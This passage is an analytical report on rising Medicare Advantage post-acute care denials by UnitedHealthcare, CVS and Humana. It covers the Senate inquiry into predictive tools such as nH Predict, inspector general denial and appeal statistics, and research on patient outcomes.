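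None of this establishes that either tool caused the rise in post-acute denials. The minutes concern prior authorization in general, and the staff did not report how widely UnitedHealthcare used the approval model or whether the model handled nursing facility requests in 2021 and 2022. In January 2023, after that period, an Optum employee discussed "auto determination", another name for the model, at a meeting about naviHealth.

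### Predicting which patients would appeal

That meeting was the second for a group of UnitedHealthcare employees looking for ways to use machine learning in post-acute care. An email summarising it noted "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates". The group wondered whether software could learn from past appeals and flag similar new cases.

One of the group's stated aims was "making the correct decision early in the process", which would be good for everybody. Reversed denials are some of the best evidence an insurer has of its own mistakes, and an honest company would want to learn from them. The group also asked what it could do "to change the outcome of the appeal", which might mean fixing the original decision or defending it better.

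The software's effect would depend heavily on whether it predicted mistaken denials or likely appeals. Suppose the plan has refused two women for the same bad reason. One has a daughter who will fight the decision, and the other lives alone and will probably give up. A model that predicted mistaken denials would flag both cases, but one that predicted appeals might flag only the first. The plan could then approve the first woman's request and keep the money it saved by refusing the second. In the formula given earlier, the plan would avoid the cost of losing appeals while keeping every denial that nobody challenges.

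The staff suspected the second purpose because the emails mention cases "which may result in an appeal" rather than wrongful denials in general. The suspicion is reasonable, but it rests on a few lines from an exploratory discussion, and the report does not show that UnitedHealthcare built such a model. CVS had listed forecasting appeal volume as a "top priority" in March 2020 but never put its model into use.

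### Fewer nursing facilities, more care at home

The staff also connected the denials to home care. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare processed more than four times as many requests for home health care as in 2021, an increase far larger than its membership growth could explain. This looks like the pattern the inspector general had warned about, in which insurers refuse to cover care in a facility and offer visiting nurses instead.

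UnitedHealthcare gave the staff other reasons. It had begun requiring approval for some home care that previously needed none, which would increase the number of requests even if no patient's care changed. It also said that it had expanded its role in managing home care after Medicare changed the unit of payment from 60 days to 30, and that families had come to prefer home care during the pandemic. The change in approval rules is a serious objection, and the staff acknowledged that they could not tell how many home care patients had first been refused a nursing facility. Preference is a weaker explanation for the jump, since use of home health care in traditional Medicare fell slightly that year.

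naviHealth was trying to limit home care too. The January 2022 presentation that mentioned nH Predict's role in placement also described a programme, starting in Georgia, that would save money by reducing the number of home visits per patient. A woman refused a nursing facility could therefore find that the plan was also economising on the alternative.

### What CVS earned from refusing

At CVS, the staff found less change in denial rates but much more information about money. According to a May 2019 presentation, the company had avoided more than $660 million in inpatient costs for its Medicare Advantage members in 2018, mostly by refusing admissions. The figure covers ordinary hospital stays as well as post-acute care.

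In an October 2022 presentation, CVS estimated that automating up to 174,000 inpatient approvals across all its types of insurance would save at most $13.3 million in staff time, or about $76 each. Its 225,000 inpatient denials had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,100 each. Insurers often present automation as a way to give patients faster approvals, but CVS saved far more from each denial than it expected to save by automating an approval.

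That difference affected what CVS was willing to change. According to the agenda for a March 2022 meeting, the company had "de-prioritized" a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". The agenda doesn't establish that those savings came from wrongful denials.

Between 2019 and 2022, the number of post-acute requests CVS sent through the process grew by 57.5 percent, while its membership grew by about 40 percent. Its denial rate rose only slightly, but the number of denials rose by about 70 percent, from roughly 36,000 to 61,000.

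### The model that approved too much

In 2019, CVS tested a model that estimated how likely it was to approve an inpatient request, so that it could approve the most likely ones without human review. It trained the model on requests from 2017 and most of 2018, then tested it on later requests at two settings. For Medicare Advantage requests, the "Maximize savings" setting produced a net gain of $3.6 million, while "Maximize auto-approvals" produced a net loss of just over $400,000.

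The difference came from what CVS called mistakes, which were automatic approvals of requests that its personnel thought it should deny. The mistake rate was 1.5 percent under the cautious setting and 2.1 percent under the generous one. Over nearly half a million requests, the extra mistakes cost more than $8 million.

The staff concluded that the generous setting "jeopardized profits". That overstates a $400,000 loss at a company that credited denials with saving $660 million in a year. The staff explain in a footnote that the setting approved cases up to the point where the saving in staff time equalled the expected cost of mistakes, so CVS should have expected a result close to zero.

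The definition of a mistake is more troubling, because the model learned from CVS's past decisions, much as nH Predict learns from past stays. If CVS had wrongly refused care to a woman with a broken hip, a model that approved her request would have made a "mistake", and correcting it would have taught the model to repeat CVS's error. At the cautious setting, the mistake rate was 0.5 percent for ordinary hospital admissions and 5.2 percent for post-acute care. A later presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2 percent of Medicare Advantage admissions overall but only 2 percent of post-acute ones.

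A post-acute patient would therefore nearly always have had to wait for a person to review her request, even if software could have approved it. That may be sensible caution about a difficult kind of case. CVS did not use the model for admissions during the years the staff studied. It introduced the model in May 2023, only for nursing facilities.

### Software chosen to meet a savings target

Post-Acute Analytics is the report's clearest case of an insurer turning to AI to spend less on care. This outside company's product monitored nursing facility patients through their electronic records. CVS listed "Medical Cost Savings" as the product's main value.

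On 21 April 2021, a CVS vice president told colleagues that she had to find $19.5 million in savings for the Medicare business by the middle of the following week. One suggestion was "Deploy PAA?", referring to Post-Acute Analytics. A colleague added, "They need the moves fast for their bid", apparently meaning the bid that a Medicare Advantage insurer submits each June. Of the ideas staff collected to meet the target, Post-Acute Analytics had the largest projected saving.

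CVS first expected to save about $4 million a year. By November, it projected savings of $77.3 million over three years, partly because it planned to expand the product from Ohio and Kentucky across its Medicare Advantage division. The staff did not report how much CVS actually saved.

If the product worked, CVS planned to create a team of medical reviewers and judge the team partly by how much it reduced stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities. This would have created the same kind of pressure as naviHealth's length-of-stay target, but on the physicians who sign denials. The staff found the plan but did not report that CVS ever set up the team. CVS stopped using Post-Acute Analytics in 2023.

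In another CVS email exchange, from January 2022, an employee proposed tracking how often staff referred cases to doctors, and a manager replied by tying the effort's success to how often the doctors then denied them. A high denial rate could show that staff were referring only doubtful cases, but a doctor who knew about the measure could take it as a reason to deny more. CVS's reviewers could also see the software's recommendations, although the company said it did not direct them to read or rely on these.

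### Humana's training sessions

Senate staff could not tell whether, or how much, Humana used automation to deny care. Most of what they found in its documents was about people training other people.

In late 2019, a lead medical director revised the template letters that Humana used to refuse places in rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals. He called the changes "important for denial purposes" and said the hospital criteria were the main reason Humana could "uphold a denial on appeal". Senate staff acknowledged, however, that the new letters were generally clearer and stated Medicare's criteria accurately. Patients need a clear explanation of a refusal to contest it, and an insurer with a good reason for refusing should be able to defend its decision.

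Humana also held practice sessions in which reviewers voted on a sample case. In June 2020, seven reviewers split four to three on whether to deny a patient admission to a long-term care hospital, which is a fair reason for more training. Sessions in November and December 2021 each had more than 120 reviewers, and in both the correct answer was to deny. The December slides stressed that long-term care hospitals are a "high cost intervention" and also suggested raising the "surprise question" with the patient's doctor. Palliative care doctors use this question, which asks whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year, to recognise people near the end of life.

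The staff noted that Humana's denial rate for these hospitals rose by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022 and suggested that the emphasis on cost had contributed. But the rate was low in 2020, when Humana suspended prior authorization in some places during the pandemic. Measured from 2019, the increase was 7 percent. Between 2021 and 2022, Humana's rate rose by 12 percentage points, while UnitedHealthcare's rose by more than 14 and CVS's by 7, although their reviewers had not attended Humana's training sessions. The training may have had an effect, but these figures can't separate it from other causes.

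Some of Humana's reviewers objected to letters that mentioned hospice as an alternative. They worried that Humana would appear to be refusing treatment because the patient was dying. Humana made the wording optional in June 2022, but still instructed new doctors in a March 2023 training script to consider whether hospice was more appropriate. The guidelines Humana followed do require reviewers to consider hospice. Humana would also save money if a patient chose hospice, because traditional Medicare pays for it even when the patient belongs to a private plan.

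There is much less evidence about AI at Humana. In its policies, Humana preferred the term "augmented intelligence" and left decisions to clinicians, but noted that "certain third parties" might use "Artificial Intelligence systems". The staff inferred from this change of wording that contractors such as naviHealth may have had more freedom to leave people out of decisions. The wording gives that inference little support, because the same sentence said that the guidelines covered those contractors "where applicable". Humana's contract with naviHealth describes nH Predict, under its older name LiveSafe, as a "clinical decision support tool".

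### How the insurers replied

All three companies rejected the report when it came out, in statements published in Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. Humana called the report "a partisan report laden with errors" and said Blumenthal's team had refused to correct mistakes Humana found in redacted excerpts. The published statement did not list the mistakes.

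Democratic staff wrote the report, and Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) placed it in a series of Democratic inquiries into these insurers. The staff chose which few documents to quote out of 280,000 pages. They put some of their most important qualifications only in footnotes, including the end of Post-Acute Analytics and that clinicians made the extra denials in UnitedHealthcare's test. But the denial rates came from the companies, and none of the companies disputed those rates in their statements.

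CVS objected that many of the documents were old, were drafts, or recorded discussions that led to no action. That objection fits the two-setting model and the forecasting of appeals, but not Post-Acute Analytics, which CVS had approved for use in 16 states by the end of 2022. CVS also pointed to a perfect score in a recent Medicare audit, and Humana to an audit that found nothing wrong with its post-acute decisions. The CVS audit tested compliance with rules that took effect in 2024, so it can't show how the company behaved from 2019 to 2022.

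UnitedHealthcare replied that the report left out Medicare criteria "demanding greater scrutiny around post-acute care". Those criteria could explain why insurers refuse post-acute care more often than other services. But the staff found that, apart from the pandemic waivers, the admission criteria had not changed substantially since 2019, so they don't explain why UnitedHealthcare's own denial rate more than doubled in two years.

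### The letters of 2025 and 2026

When Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, Blumenthal became the subcommittee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. He could still ask for documents but could no longer issue a subpoena by himself. In October, Blumenthal (2025), in *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC*, asked UnitedHealthcare whether it still barred AI from making final denials, which predictive tools it used, and what it had done since the report to stop them from "unduly influencing" clinicians. He gave the company eight days to answer and complained that the public had "little more than insurers' promises." He sent similar letters to Humana and CVS. According to Ross (2025), in *Top Democrat demands more detail from Medicare insurers*, CVS said it would respond, while UnitedHealthcare and Humana did not comment to the press.

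In July 2026, Blumenthal wrote to the three companies again, this time with Josh Hawley, a Republican who also sits on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Hawley's involvement makes the inquiry harder to dismiss as partisan. Their letter to UnitedHealthcare repeats the three AI questions almost word for word and cites the October letter without mentioning a reply. UnitedHealthcare may not have answered, or the senators may have found its answer inadequate.

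The senators argued that new figures from the inspector general showed the denials had continued or become worse. The change since 2022 varies by company and type of facility. Humana's denial rate for nursing facilities had more than doubled by June 2024, as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted in its letter to the company. UnitedHealthcare's had risen by only 0.3 percentage points, and its rate for rehabilitation facilities had fallen from 71.4 to 66 percent, a decline the senators did not mention. They wrote that the small rise at nursing facilities would mean thousands of extra denials a year, but at UnitedHealthcare's 2022 volume it would mean about 800.

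The senators also asked each insurer for figures that the 2024 report lacked: how many Notices of Medicare Non-Coverage it had issued each year since 2023, how long patients had been in the facility when they received one, how many won their appeals, and how soon those patients received another notice. These figures would show whether plans were ending stays earlier or repeatedly trying to end the same stay. The senators did not ask how the notice dates compared with nH Predict's projections, although their request for all records on the use of algorithms might reveal this.

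The companies had until 28 July to respond. CVS again promised a reply, and a UnitedHealth spokesperson said the company does "not use AI to deny care" (Ross and Herman, 2026, *Medicare Advantage insurers face new bipartisan scrutiny over AI and care denials*). Humana declined to comment, according to Becker's *Senators press UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS on AI-driven Medicare Advantage coverage decisions*. UnitedHealth's statement addresses who makes the denial. It doesn't explain how the company keeps its software from swaying that person, which the senators had also asked.

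In November 2026, Congressmen Chris Pappas and Lloyd Doggett led 23 House members in asking the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, for a wider investigation into how insurers and hospitals use AI in administration (Pappas, *Pappas Leads Call for GAO Investigation into AI Use by Hospitals*, 2026).

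## What denial and appeal statistics show

The Senate staff learned how often three insurers refused post-acute care, but they had no medical records to judge the refusals by. The health department's inspector general had examined some records two years earlier. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022) examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization requests that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians read the medical records in some cases. The investigators estimated that 13 percent of the denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have paid for it.

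Two kinds of mistake were common. Some insurers applied clinical criteria that Medicare doesn't have, such as requiring an x-ray before a more advanced scan. Others said the file lacked documents, although the reviewers found enough in it to justify the care. Medicare's guidance at the time was too vague to settle whether insurers could add their own criteria, so some of the 13 percent may have been lawful.

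The estimate covers every kind of service. Stays in post-acute facilities were prominent among the wrongly refused requests, which might mean that insurers judged these requests badly or only that they refused many of them. A sample of 250 has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, if we treat it as a simple random sample. The sample dates from the month before UnitedHealth's plans began using naviHealth.

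Even so, it makes a useful comparison with appeal results. The reviewers found that about one in eight denials was bad, whereas the inspector general reported in 2018 that insurers reversed about 75 percent of the denials that patients and providers appealed between 2014 and 2016. The reversal rate on appeal therefore seems to be a poor estimate of the error rate among all denials. The periods differ, and the 75 percent included refusals to pay for care already given, but those differences seem too small to explain the gap.

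### Denials across Medicare Advantage

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 percent of the total. Patients and providers appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the denials that were appealed. These reversals, about 380,000 in all, made up 9 percent of all denials.

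Denial rates are hard to compare across insurers because the number of requests per member varies. UnitedHealth refused 12.8 percent of requests and Elevance, another large insurer, only 4.2 percent. But UnitedHealth received one request per member and Elevance received three, so both issued about 13 denials for every 100 members. An insurer's denial rate will also rise if it stops requiring approval for services it nearly always approves, even if it issues no additional denials.

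Traditional Medicare, which has no shareholders, denied 22.9 percent of the requests it reviewed in the 2024 fiscal year. It requires approval for only a few services, several of which it chose because they were overused, so a high denial rate may partly reflect a good choice of services to review. But its patients won 28.7 percent of their first appeals in 2022, while Medicare Advantage members won more than 80 percent.

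### Nursing facility requests in June 2024

Comparisons between insurers are fairer when they cover the same kind of care. For two studies published in June 2026, the inspector general collected data from 19 insurers on the requests for post-acute admission that they or their contractors processed in June 2024. These insurers covered 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members.

*Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026) reports that insurers received about 109,400 requests for skilled nursing facility care and denied about 13,500 of them (12 percent). Patients and their providers appealed 2,445 of the denials (18 percent), and the insurers reversed 2,313 of those (95 percent).

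Out of 1,000 requests, insurers denied about 120. Patients appealed about 22 of those denials and won about 20, which left about 100 denials in place. The appeal results don't show whether those 100 were right.

The insurer with the lowest denial rate, 0.4 percent, denied one of 242 requests. Molina had the highest rate, denying 23 percent of 591 requests. UnitedHealth and Humana denied 12.9 and 13.5 percent, but they received so many requests that they issued about two thirds of all the denials.

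UnitedHealth also received 42 percent of the appeals and reversed its denials in 99.7 percent of them, upholding about three out of more than 1,000. Healthcare Dive reported that the inspector general attributed the high overall reversal rate largely to UnitedHealth. However, the other 18 insurers still reversed about 91 percent of the denials appealed to them.

Patients who appealed waited about six days for a decision, and 17 percent waited ten days or more, according to Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*. Most would have spent that time in the hospital. KFF notes that many plans charge members a daily share of the cost of a hospital stay, so a patient who won her appeal could still owe money for the days she spent waiting.

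LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that for-profit plans denied 13 percent of nursing facility requests and non-profit plans denied 8 percent. The inspector general took this as a sign that financial incentives may be part of the cause. That is plausible, but the plans may also differ in their members, regions and ties to hospitals. The three largest insurers ran only for-profit plans, so the comparison is partly between very large companies and smaller ones.

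### People who already live in a nursing home

Insurers and contractors refused 40 percent of requests from nursing home residents and 11 percent of those from everyone else. LeadingAge had asked the inspector general to investigate after its members noticed more such refusals. Some insurers said residents could return to their nursing home and receive occasional skilled nursing or outpatient therapy there. Others thought some residents, including those with cognitive impairments, were too ill to "meaningfully participate" in daily therapy.

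Both reasons could be sound for a particular patient, but the plan also saves money when a resident gets less therapy.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that naviHealth's denial rate for residents was nearly 50 percent higher than that of other Medicare Advantage insurers. Neither side had these figures in 2023, when naviHealth's employees told reporters that its physicians usually refused residents. If naviHealth handled half of the residents' requests, as it did of requests in general, it refused a little under half of them and the other insurers refused about a third. That is a smaller share than the employees described, but the data come from seven months after naviHealth told its frontline staff that they could approve more of these cases themselves, so the earlier rate may have been higher.

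### Rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals

Insurers refused more expensive care far more often. The second study, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* gives denial rates for the largest insurers and for naviHealth, which worked for several of the 19 insurers.

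| Who decided | Rehabilitation requests denied | Long-term care hospital requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 66% | 71% |
| Humana | 54% | 72% |
| CVS | 51% | 80% |
| The 16 other insurers | 41% | 42% |
| All 19 insurers | 54% | 65% |
| naviHealth, for its clients | 68% | 73% |

An insurer's size doesn't fully explain its denial rate. TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* reports that Highmark, a smaller insurer, refused 73 percent of its long-term care hospital requests, although it had only 63. At the other extreme, the insurer owned by the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center refused 8 percent.

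Patients appealed these denials more often than nursing facility denials but won less often. The next table uses the inspector general's percentages to show what would happen to 1,000 requests of each kind through the first appeal.

| Out of 1,000 requests | Nursing facility | Rehabilitation facility | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer denies | 120 | 540 | 650 |
| Patient appeals | 22 | 167 | 234 |
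| Insurer reverses | 20 | 72 | 84 |
| Denial stands | 100 | 468 | 566 |

Insurers overturned 95 percent of the denials that were appealed for nursing facilities, 43 percent for rehabilitation and 36 percent for long-term care hospitals. As a share of all denials, including those nobody appealed, the rates were much closer, at 17 percent for nursing facilities and 13 percent for each of the others.

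Overturn rates also varied within a single company. CVS reversed more than 80 percent of the rehabilitation denials that patients appealed, but only 10 percent of those for long-term care hospitals. Humana reversed 14 percent of its rehabilitation denials. Humana's lower rate could mean that it made better decisions in the first place, or that it was less willing to reverse bad ones.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

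Patients choose which denials to appeal, so the appealed cases are not a random sample of denials. Suppose 25 of 100 denials are wrong. Hospital discharge planners who know Medicare's rules spot most of the mistakes and help patients appeal 17 of them, along with one denial that was justified. The insurer reverses the 17 and upholds the other. The overturn rate is 94 percent of appeals, even though only 25 percent of all denials were wrong.

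Now suppose that 95 of the 100 denials are wrong, and that whether a patient appeals depends only on whether she has a daughter with time to make phone calls. Eighteen patients appeal and 17 win. The appeal statistics are the same as in the first case, but nearly four times as many denials are wrong.

The 95 percent overturn rate for nursing facility denials is therefore consistent with a wide range of error rates. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld denial was right, between 17 and 99 percent of the denials were wrong, because insurers reversed 17 percent of the 13,500 denials and upheld 132.

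The lower limit isn't firm either. A hospital may leave out a document and supply it on appeal, in which case the first reviewer made a reasonable decision on the file she had. If a third of the reversals happened this way, the lower limit would fall from 17 to about 11 percent. Insurers may also concede cases they could have won, to protect their star ratings. The lower limit could also be too low, because the insurer decides the first appeal itself and may uphold a bad denial.

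Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but those who don't appeal don't necessarily agree with the decision. In *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), Miranda Yaver, who studies health policy at the University of Pittsburgh, said that older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal. She suggested requiring insurers to explain each reversal, which would distinguish wrong decisions from billing errors or changes in the patient's condition.

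UnitedHealth's rate of 99.7 percent is harder to explain by selection alone. Patients and hospitals would have had to pick out the bad denials almost perfectly, more than 1,000 times in a month. It seems more likely that the company routinely conceded nearly every appeal, or that so few of its denials were defensible that almost any appeal would have succeeded. Neither explanation justifies the original denials. UnitedHealth's own employees had noted a high level of appeals and reversals in post-acute care in January 2023. Seventeen months later, the company was still reversing almost every denial that was appealed, while keeping the savings from patients who did not appeal.

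### The "90 percent error rate"

The patients suing UnitedHealth allege an error rate for nH Predict based on the share of appeals that patients win. They also allege that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal.

The low appeal rate limits what the 90 percent overturn rate can show. If both figures describe the same denials, patients appeal two of every 1,000 denials and nearly always win. The overturn rate covers only those two, and it would be the same whether the other 998 denials were all right or all wrong.

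The 0.2 percent figure is also far below the appeal rates in the federal data, where patients appealed 11.5 percent of all prior authorization denials and 18 percent of denials for nursing facilities. But the lawsuit is largely about coverage terminations, which patients might appeal less often. Also, 0.2 percent of policyholders is not the same as 0.2 percent of denials, since most policyholders have nothing to appeal. A low appeal rate, whatever the exact figure, supports the patients' separate argument that wrongful refusals are profitable.

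Even a true error rate for denials would not measure how accurate nH Predict's projections were.

### naviHealth's denials with and without the tool

naviHealth's denial rate for nursing facilities, 14 percent against 11 percent for insurers' own staff and 9 percent for other contractors, meant about 1,600 more denials that month than the insurers' own rate would have produced. Insurers reversed 97 percent of its denials on appeal, but that is barely above the average of 95 percent, and UnitedHealth's habit of conceding probably accounts for much of it.

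The inspector general suggested that contractors and insurers may follow different policies or interpret Medicare's rules differently, and asked whether insurers train and supervise their contractors properly. That could explain a mismatch between Humana and naviHealth. The same explanation reflects worse on UnitedHealth, which owns naviHealth and could have trained it to apply the same standard as the staff who decide appeals.

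LeadingAge, whose members lose business when insurers refuse these stays, goes further and blames the reversals on naviHealth's "algorithm or AI tools". The inspector general's data can't support that claim because they don't record whether anyone used an algorithm. According to naviHealth's sworn account, its staff stopped using nH Predict on nursing facility requests 13 months before the month studied. If so, the tool had no direct part in any of these denials.

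The refusal rates for other facilities support the same conclusion. naviHealth refused 68 percent of rehabilitation requests and 73 percent of long-term care hospital requests, and UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either. naviHealth handled more than a third of these requests. If it handled 35 percent of the rehabilitation requests, everyone else refused about 46 percent of theirs. On that assumption, naviHealth's refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher than everyone else's for rehabilitation, where UnitedHealth says the tool is not used, but only a few points higher for nursing facilities.

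If UnitedHealth's account is accurate, neither bad predictions nor reviewers' deference to a projected number of days can explain naviHealth's rehabilitation denials. A savings target or a genuine effort to stop overuse could explain them. The appeal results fit the overuse explanation better for rehabilitation, where insurers upheld more than half of the appealed denials, than for nursing facilities, where they upheld almost none. Staff might also have deferred too rigidly to some other written criteria rather than to a forecast.

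This reasoning could be wrong for two reasons. The unsigned notes in the January 2022 presentation describe coordinators using nH Predict to choose a placement, and if they did, the tool may have influenced rehabilitation requests. naviHealth's rates are also within two or three points of UnitedHealth's, so the strictness may come from UnitedHealth's policy rather than naviHealth's. Comparing naviHealth's decisions for UnitedHealth members with its decisions for similar Humana members would help show whose policy is responsible.

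None of this disproves the main accusation against nH Predict, that it shortened stays already under way. According to LeadingAge, a nursing facility typically has to submit two to four more requests during a stay to keep the payments going, and the inspector general did not count them.

### The insurers' reply

*Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* (Snowbeck, 2026) says that UnitedHealth did not comment on the studies when they came out. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, objected that the inspector general had not examined why insurers denied the requests. A denial might reflect missing documents, a provider outside the plan's network or a service the plan doesn't cover, and hospitals often supply the missing information on appeal.

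This criticism is fair, and the inspector general accepted that the data can't show whether a denial was inappropriate. But the 2022 review found that insurers called files incomplete when they contained enough information. Missing paperwork also doesn't readily explain why naviHealth refused more than other contractors did, unless hospitals sent it worse files.

AHIP also pointed to waste. In a 2018 study, the inspector general had estimated that traditional Medicare paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary. This is good evidence that some requests for rehabilitation should be refused. It is weaker evidence about nursing facilities, and it doesn't show whether insurers refuse the right patients.

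The Better Medicare Alliance, which represents Medicare Advantage plans, replied that the data were old and that insurers had since eliminated about 6.5 million prior authorizations, including more than 15 percent of those in Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealthcare announced in May 2026 that it would stop requiring approval for 30 percent of the services that had needed it. These changes may have spared many patients a wait, but nearly all Medicare Advantage members are still in plans that require approval for a nursing facility stay.

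The studies also can't show what insurers did after the Senate report, because the inspector general's data are from June 2024, four months before it was published. In their July 2026 letter, the senators describe the data as coming from about a year and a half after the report, but a footnote correctly places them a year and a half after the Senate's figures ended in 2022.

The inspector general recommended, among other things, that Medicare regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. Medicare's administrators neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations, and the inspector general lists this one as still open, with an update due on 7 December 2026. Medicare began a pilot this year to collect figures by plan and service and expects to require them from all plans in 2027, though KFF expects the data to take several years to appear. Knowing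 the contractor would make it easier to find unusual denial rates, but it would not reveal which software, if any, the contractor used on a request. The inspector general also plans to read a sample of post-acute case files, as the 2022 reviewers did for prior authorization in general, which could finally produce an estimate of how many post-acute denials were wrong.

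## Whether shorter stays and denials harmed patients

The inspector general's review of case files may show how many post-acute denials broke Medicare's rules, but it probably won't show how the patients fared. A patient may recover just as well at home after being wrongly refused a nursing facility, or decline after a refusal that the rules allowed. The insurers' best defence is their argument that many facility stays are longer than patients need, so private plans can shorten them without hurting anyone.

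### Whether patients stay too long

Spending on post-acute care varies widely between regions, but there is no evidence that patients do better where Medicare spends more, according to *How Medicare can reduce waste in post-acute care*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. This suggests waste but doesn't show which patients stay too long.

Traditional Medicare starts charging a copayment on day 21 of a stay, which allows a closer test of whether shorter stays harm patients. More patients leave on day 20, the last free day, than on any other. Recovery alone doesn't explain that peak, so researchers can use the charge to study people who leave early for financial reasons.

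Brian McGarry of the University of Rochester and colleagues concluded that leaving a week earlier did not affect rehospitalisation for 98 percent of the patients who did so, according to McKnight's, a trade publication for nursing homes. But about 30 percent of those who left on day 20 went home with no further services, so relatives may have taken over some of their care.

Werner, Konetzka and colleagues (2019) studied the same charge in *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities* and found more harm. They examined 291,134 admissions of patients who had already used some of their free days on an earlier stay. A patient who had used 15 of their 20 free days, for example, had five left. Patients with fewer free days left tended to leave sooner. Each day cut from a stay raised the share of patients readmitted within 30 days of leaving hospital by 1.5 percentage points.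 At that rate, cutting a week would add about 10 points, compared with about 2 in McGarry's study.

Differences between the patients probably explain much of the gap. Patients in the 2019 study averaged nearly six other medical conditions and were twice as likely to be readmitted as nursing facility patients in general. Early discharge could harm a sicker minority even if it is safe for most people.

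That harm need not cost a plan much. If the readmission rate rose by 1.5 percentage points, 15 more patients in every 1,000 would return to hospital, but cutting a day would still save the plan money. On the earlier figures, the savings disappear only when the rate rises by about 5 points. Werner and colleagues also found a net saving in traditional Medicare, which spent $396 less over 90 days for each day cut.

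### Comparing private plans with traditional Medicare

People choose between Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare, which makes the two groups hard to compare. *Community Discharge After Skilled Nursing Facilities* (Rivera-Hernandez, Chou and Kumar, 2024) found that 54 percent of Medicare Advantage members who entered a nursing facility in 2020 returned successfully to the community, compared with 43 percent of traditional Medicare patients. But Medicare Advantage plans attract healthier people, and some members switch to traditional Medicare once they fall ill. Adjusting for diagnoses can make the problem worse. Plans earn more when they record more diagnoses, so their members can look sicker on paper than they are.

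Denials can distort the comparison too. *Assessment of Differences in Inpatient Rehabilitation Services* (Cao, Nie and colleagues, 2020) examined more than a million admissions to rehabilitation facilities and found that private plan members were somewhat more likely to return home. However, private plans refuse many requests for these facilities. If they approve only the patients with the best prospects, the members admitted will do well regardless of what happens to those refused.

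A change in Ohio allowed a comparison that did not depend on which coverage patients chose. In 2015 the state's retired public employees had to use a Medicare Advantage plan run by Humana. In 2016 they received money to buy their own coverage, and about three quarters moved to traditional Medicare. *Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Enrollees Who Switched to Traditional Medicare* (Huckfeldt, Shier and colleagues, 2024) followed retirees hospitalized with strokes and fractures, and compared them with other Humana members in Ohio and with Kentucky retirees who still had to use a Humana plan.

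After the change, the share of Ohio patients who went to a rehabilitation facility rose by about 10 percentage points, from 5 percent. Readmissions and deaths within 30 days did not change significantly, but the study was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. Compared with the other Humana members, the death rate could have fallen by as much as 1.6 points or risen by as much as 4, from about 7 percent. The study also did not measure whether patients could walk or dress themselves, and restoring those abilities is the main purpose of rehabilitation.

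*Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* (Roy, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest evidence for the insurers. The researchers started with 7.3 million patients hospitalized in 2015 or 2021. Between those years, private plans grew from 32 to 46 percent of Medicare. The researchers looked for private plan members in 2021 who resembled traditional Medicare patients from 2015, because these people would probably have stayed in traditional Medicare if private plans had not spread. They then compared the change in outcomes for this group with the change for people likely to choose traditional Medicare in both years.

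Nursing facility stays fell by 6.3 days more in the private plan group than in the comparison group. Over the 100 days after leaving hospital, the private plan group's readmission rate was 1.5 percentage points lower and its death rate was 0.3 points lower. A slightly larger share of its nursing facility patients improved in everyday tasks such as dressing and bathing. If private plans had been sending many typical patients home too early, some of these outcomes should have been worse in the private plan group.

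The matching was imperfect. Among the 2015 patients who stood in for the new plan members, 44 percent had Medicaid as well as Medicare, compared with 21 percent of the 2021 members. The researchers adjusted for this, but the adjustment may not have fully corrected for such a large difference. They also left out patients who went to rehabilitation facilities and anyone who had been in hospital, in a nursing facility or under home care in the previous 100 days. They warned that the findings may not apply to patients with the greatest needs.

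### Deaths after strokes and hip fractures

*Association of Medicare Advantage Enrollment With Post‐Acute Care Use* (2026), which includes some of the same patients, is much less reassuring because it found more deaths among Medicare Advantage members. It covers about 148,000 hospital stays for stroke and 126,000 for hip fracture in counties where private plans grew quickly between 2012 and 2017. Medicare Advantage members were less likely to go to a rehabilitation facility, by 8.9 percentage points after a stroke and 14.4 after a hip fracture. They also had slightly fewer readmissions.

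The death rate within 30 days of a stroke was 0.6 percentage points higher, which was barely statistically significant. The death rate within 90 days of a hip fracture was 1.3 percentage points higher, a relative increase of about 12 percent. The gap was widest in areas where at least a third of patients had usually gone to rehabilitation facilities. Death rates within 90 days in those areas were 2.0 percentage points higher after strokes and 2.3 percentage points higher after hip fractures.

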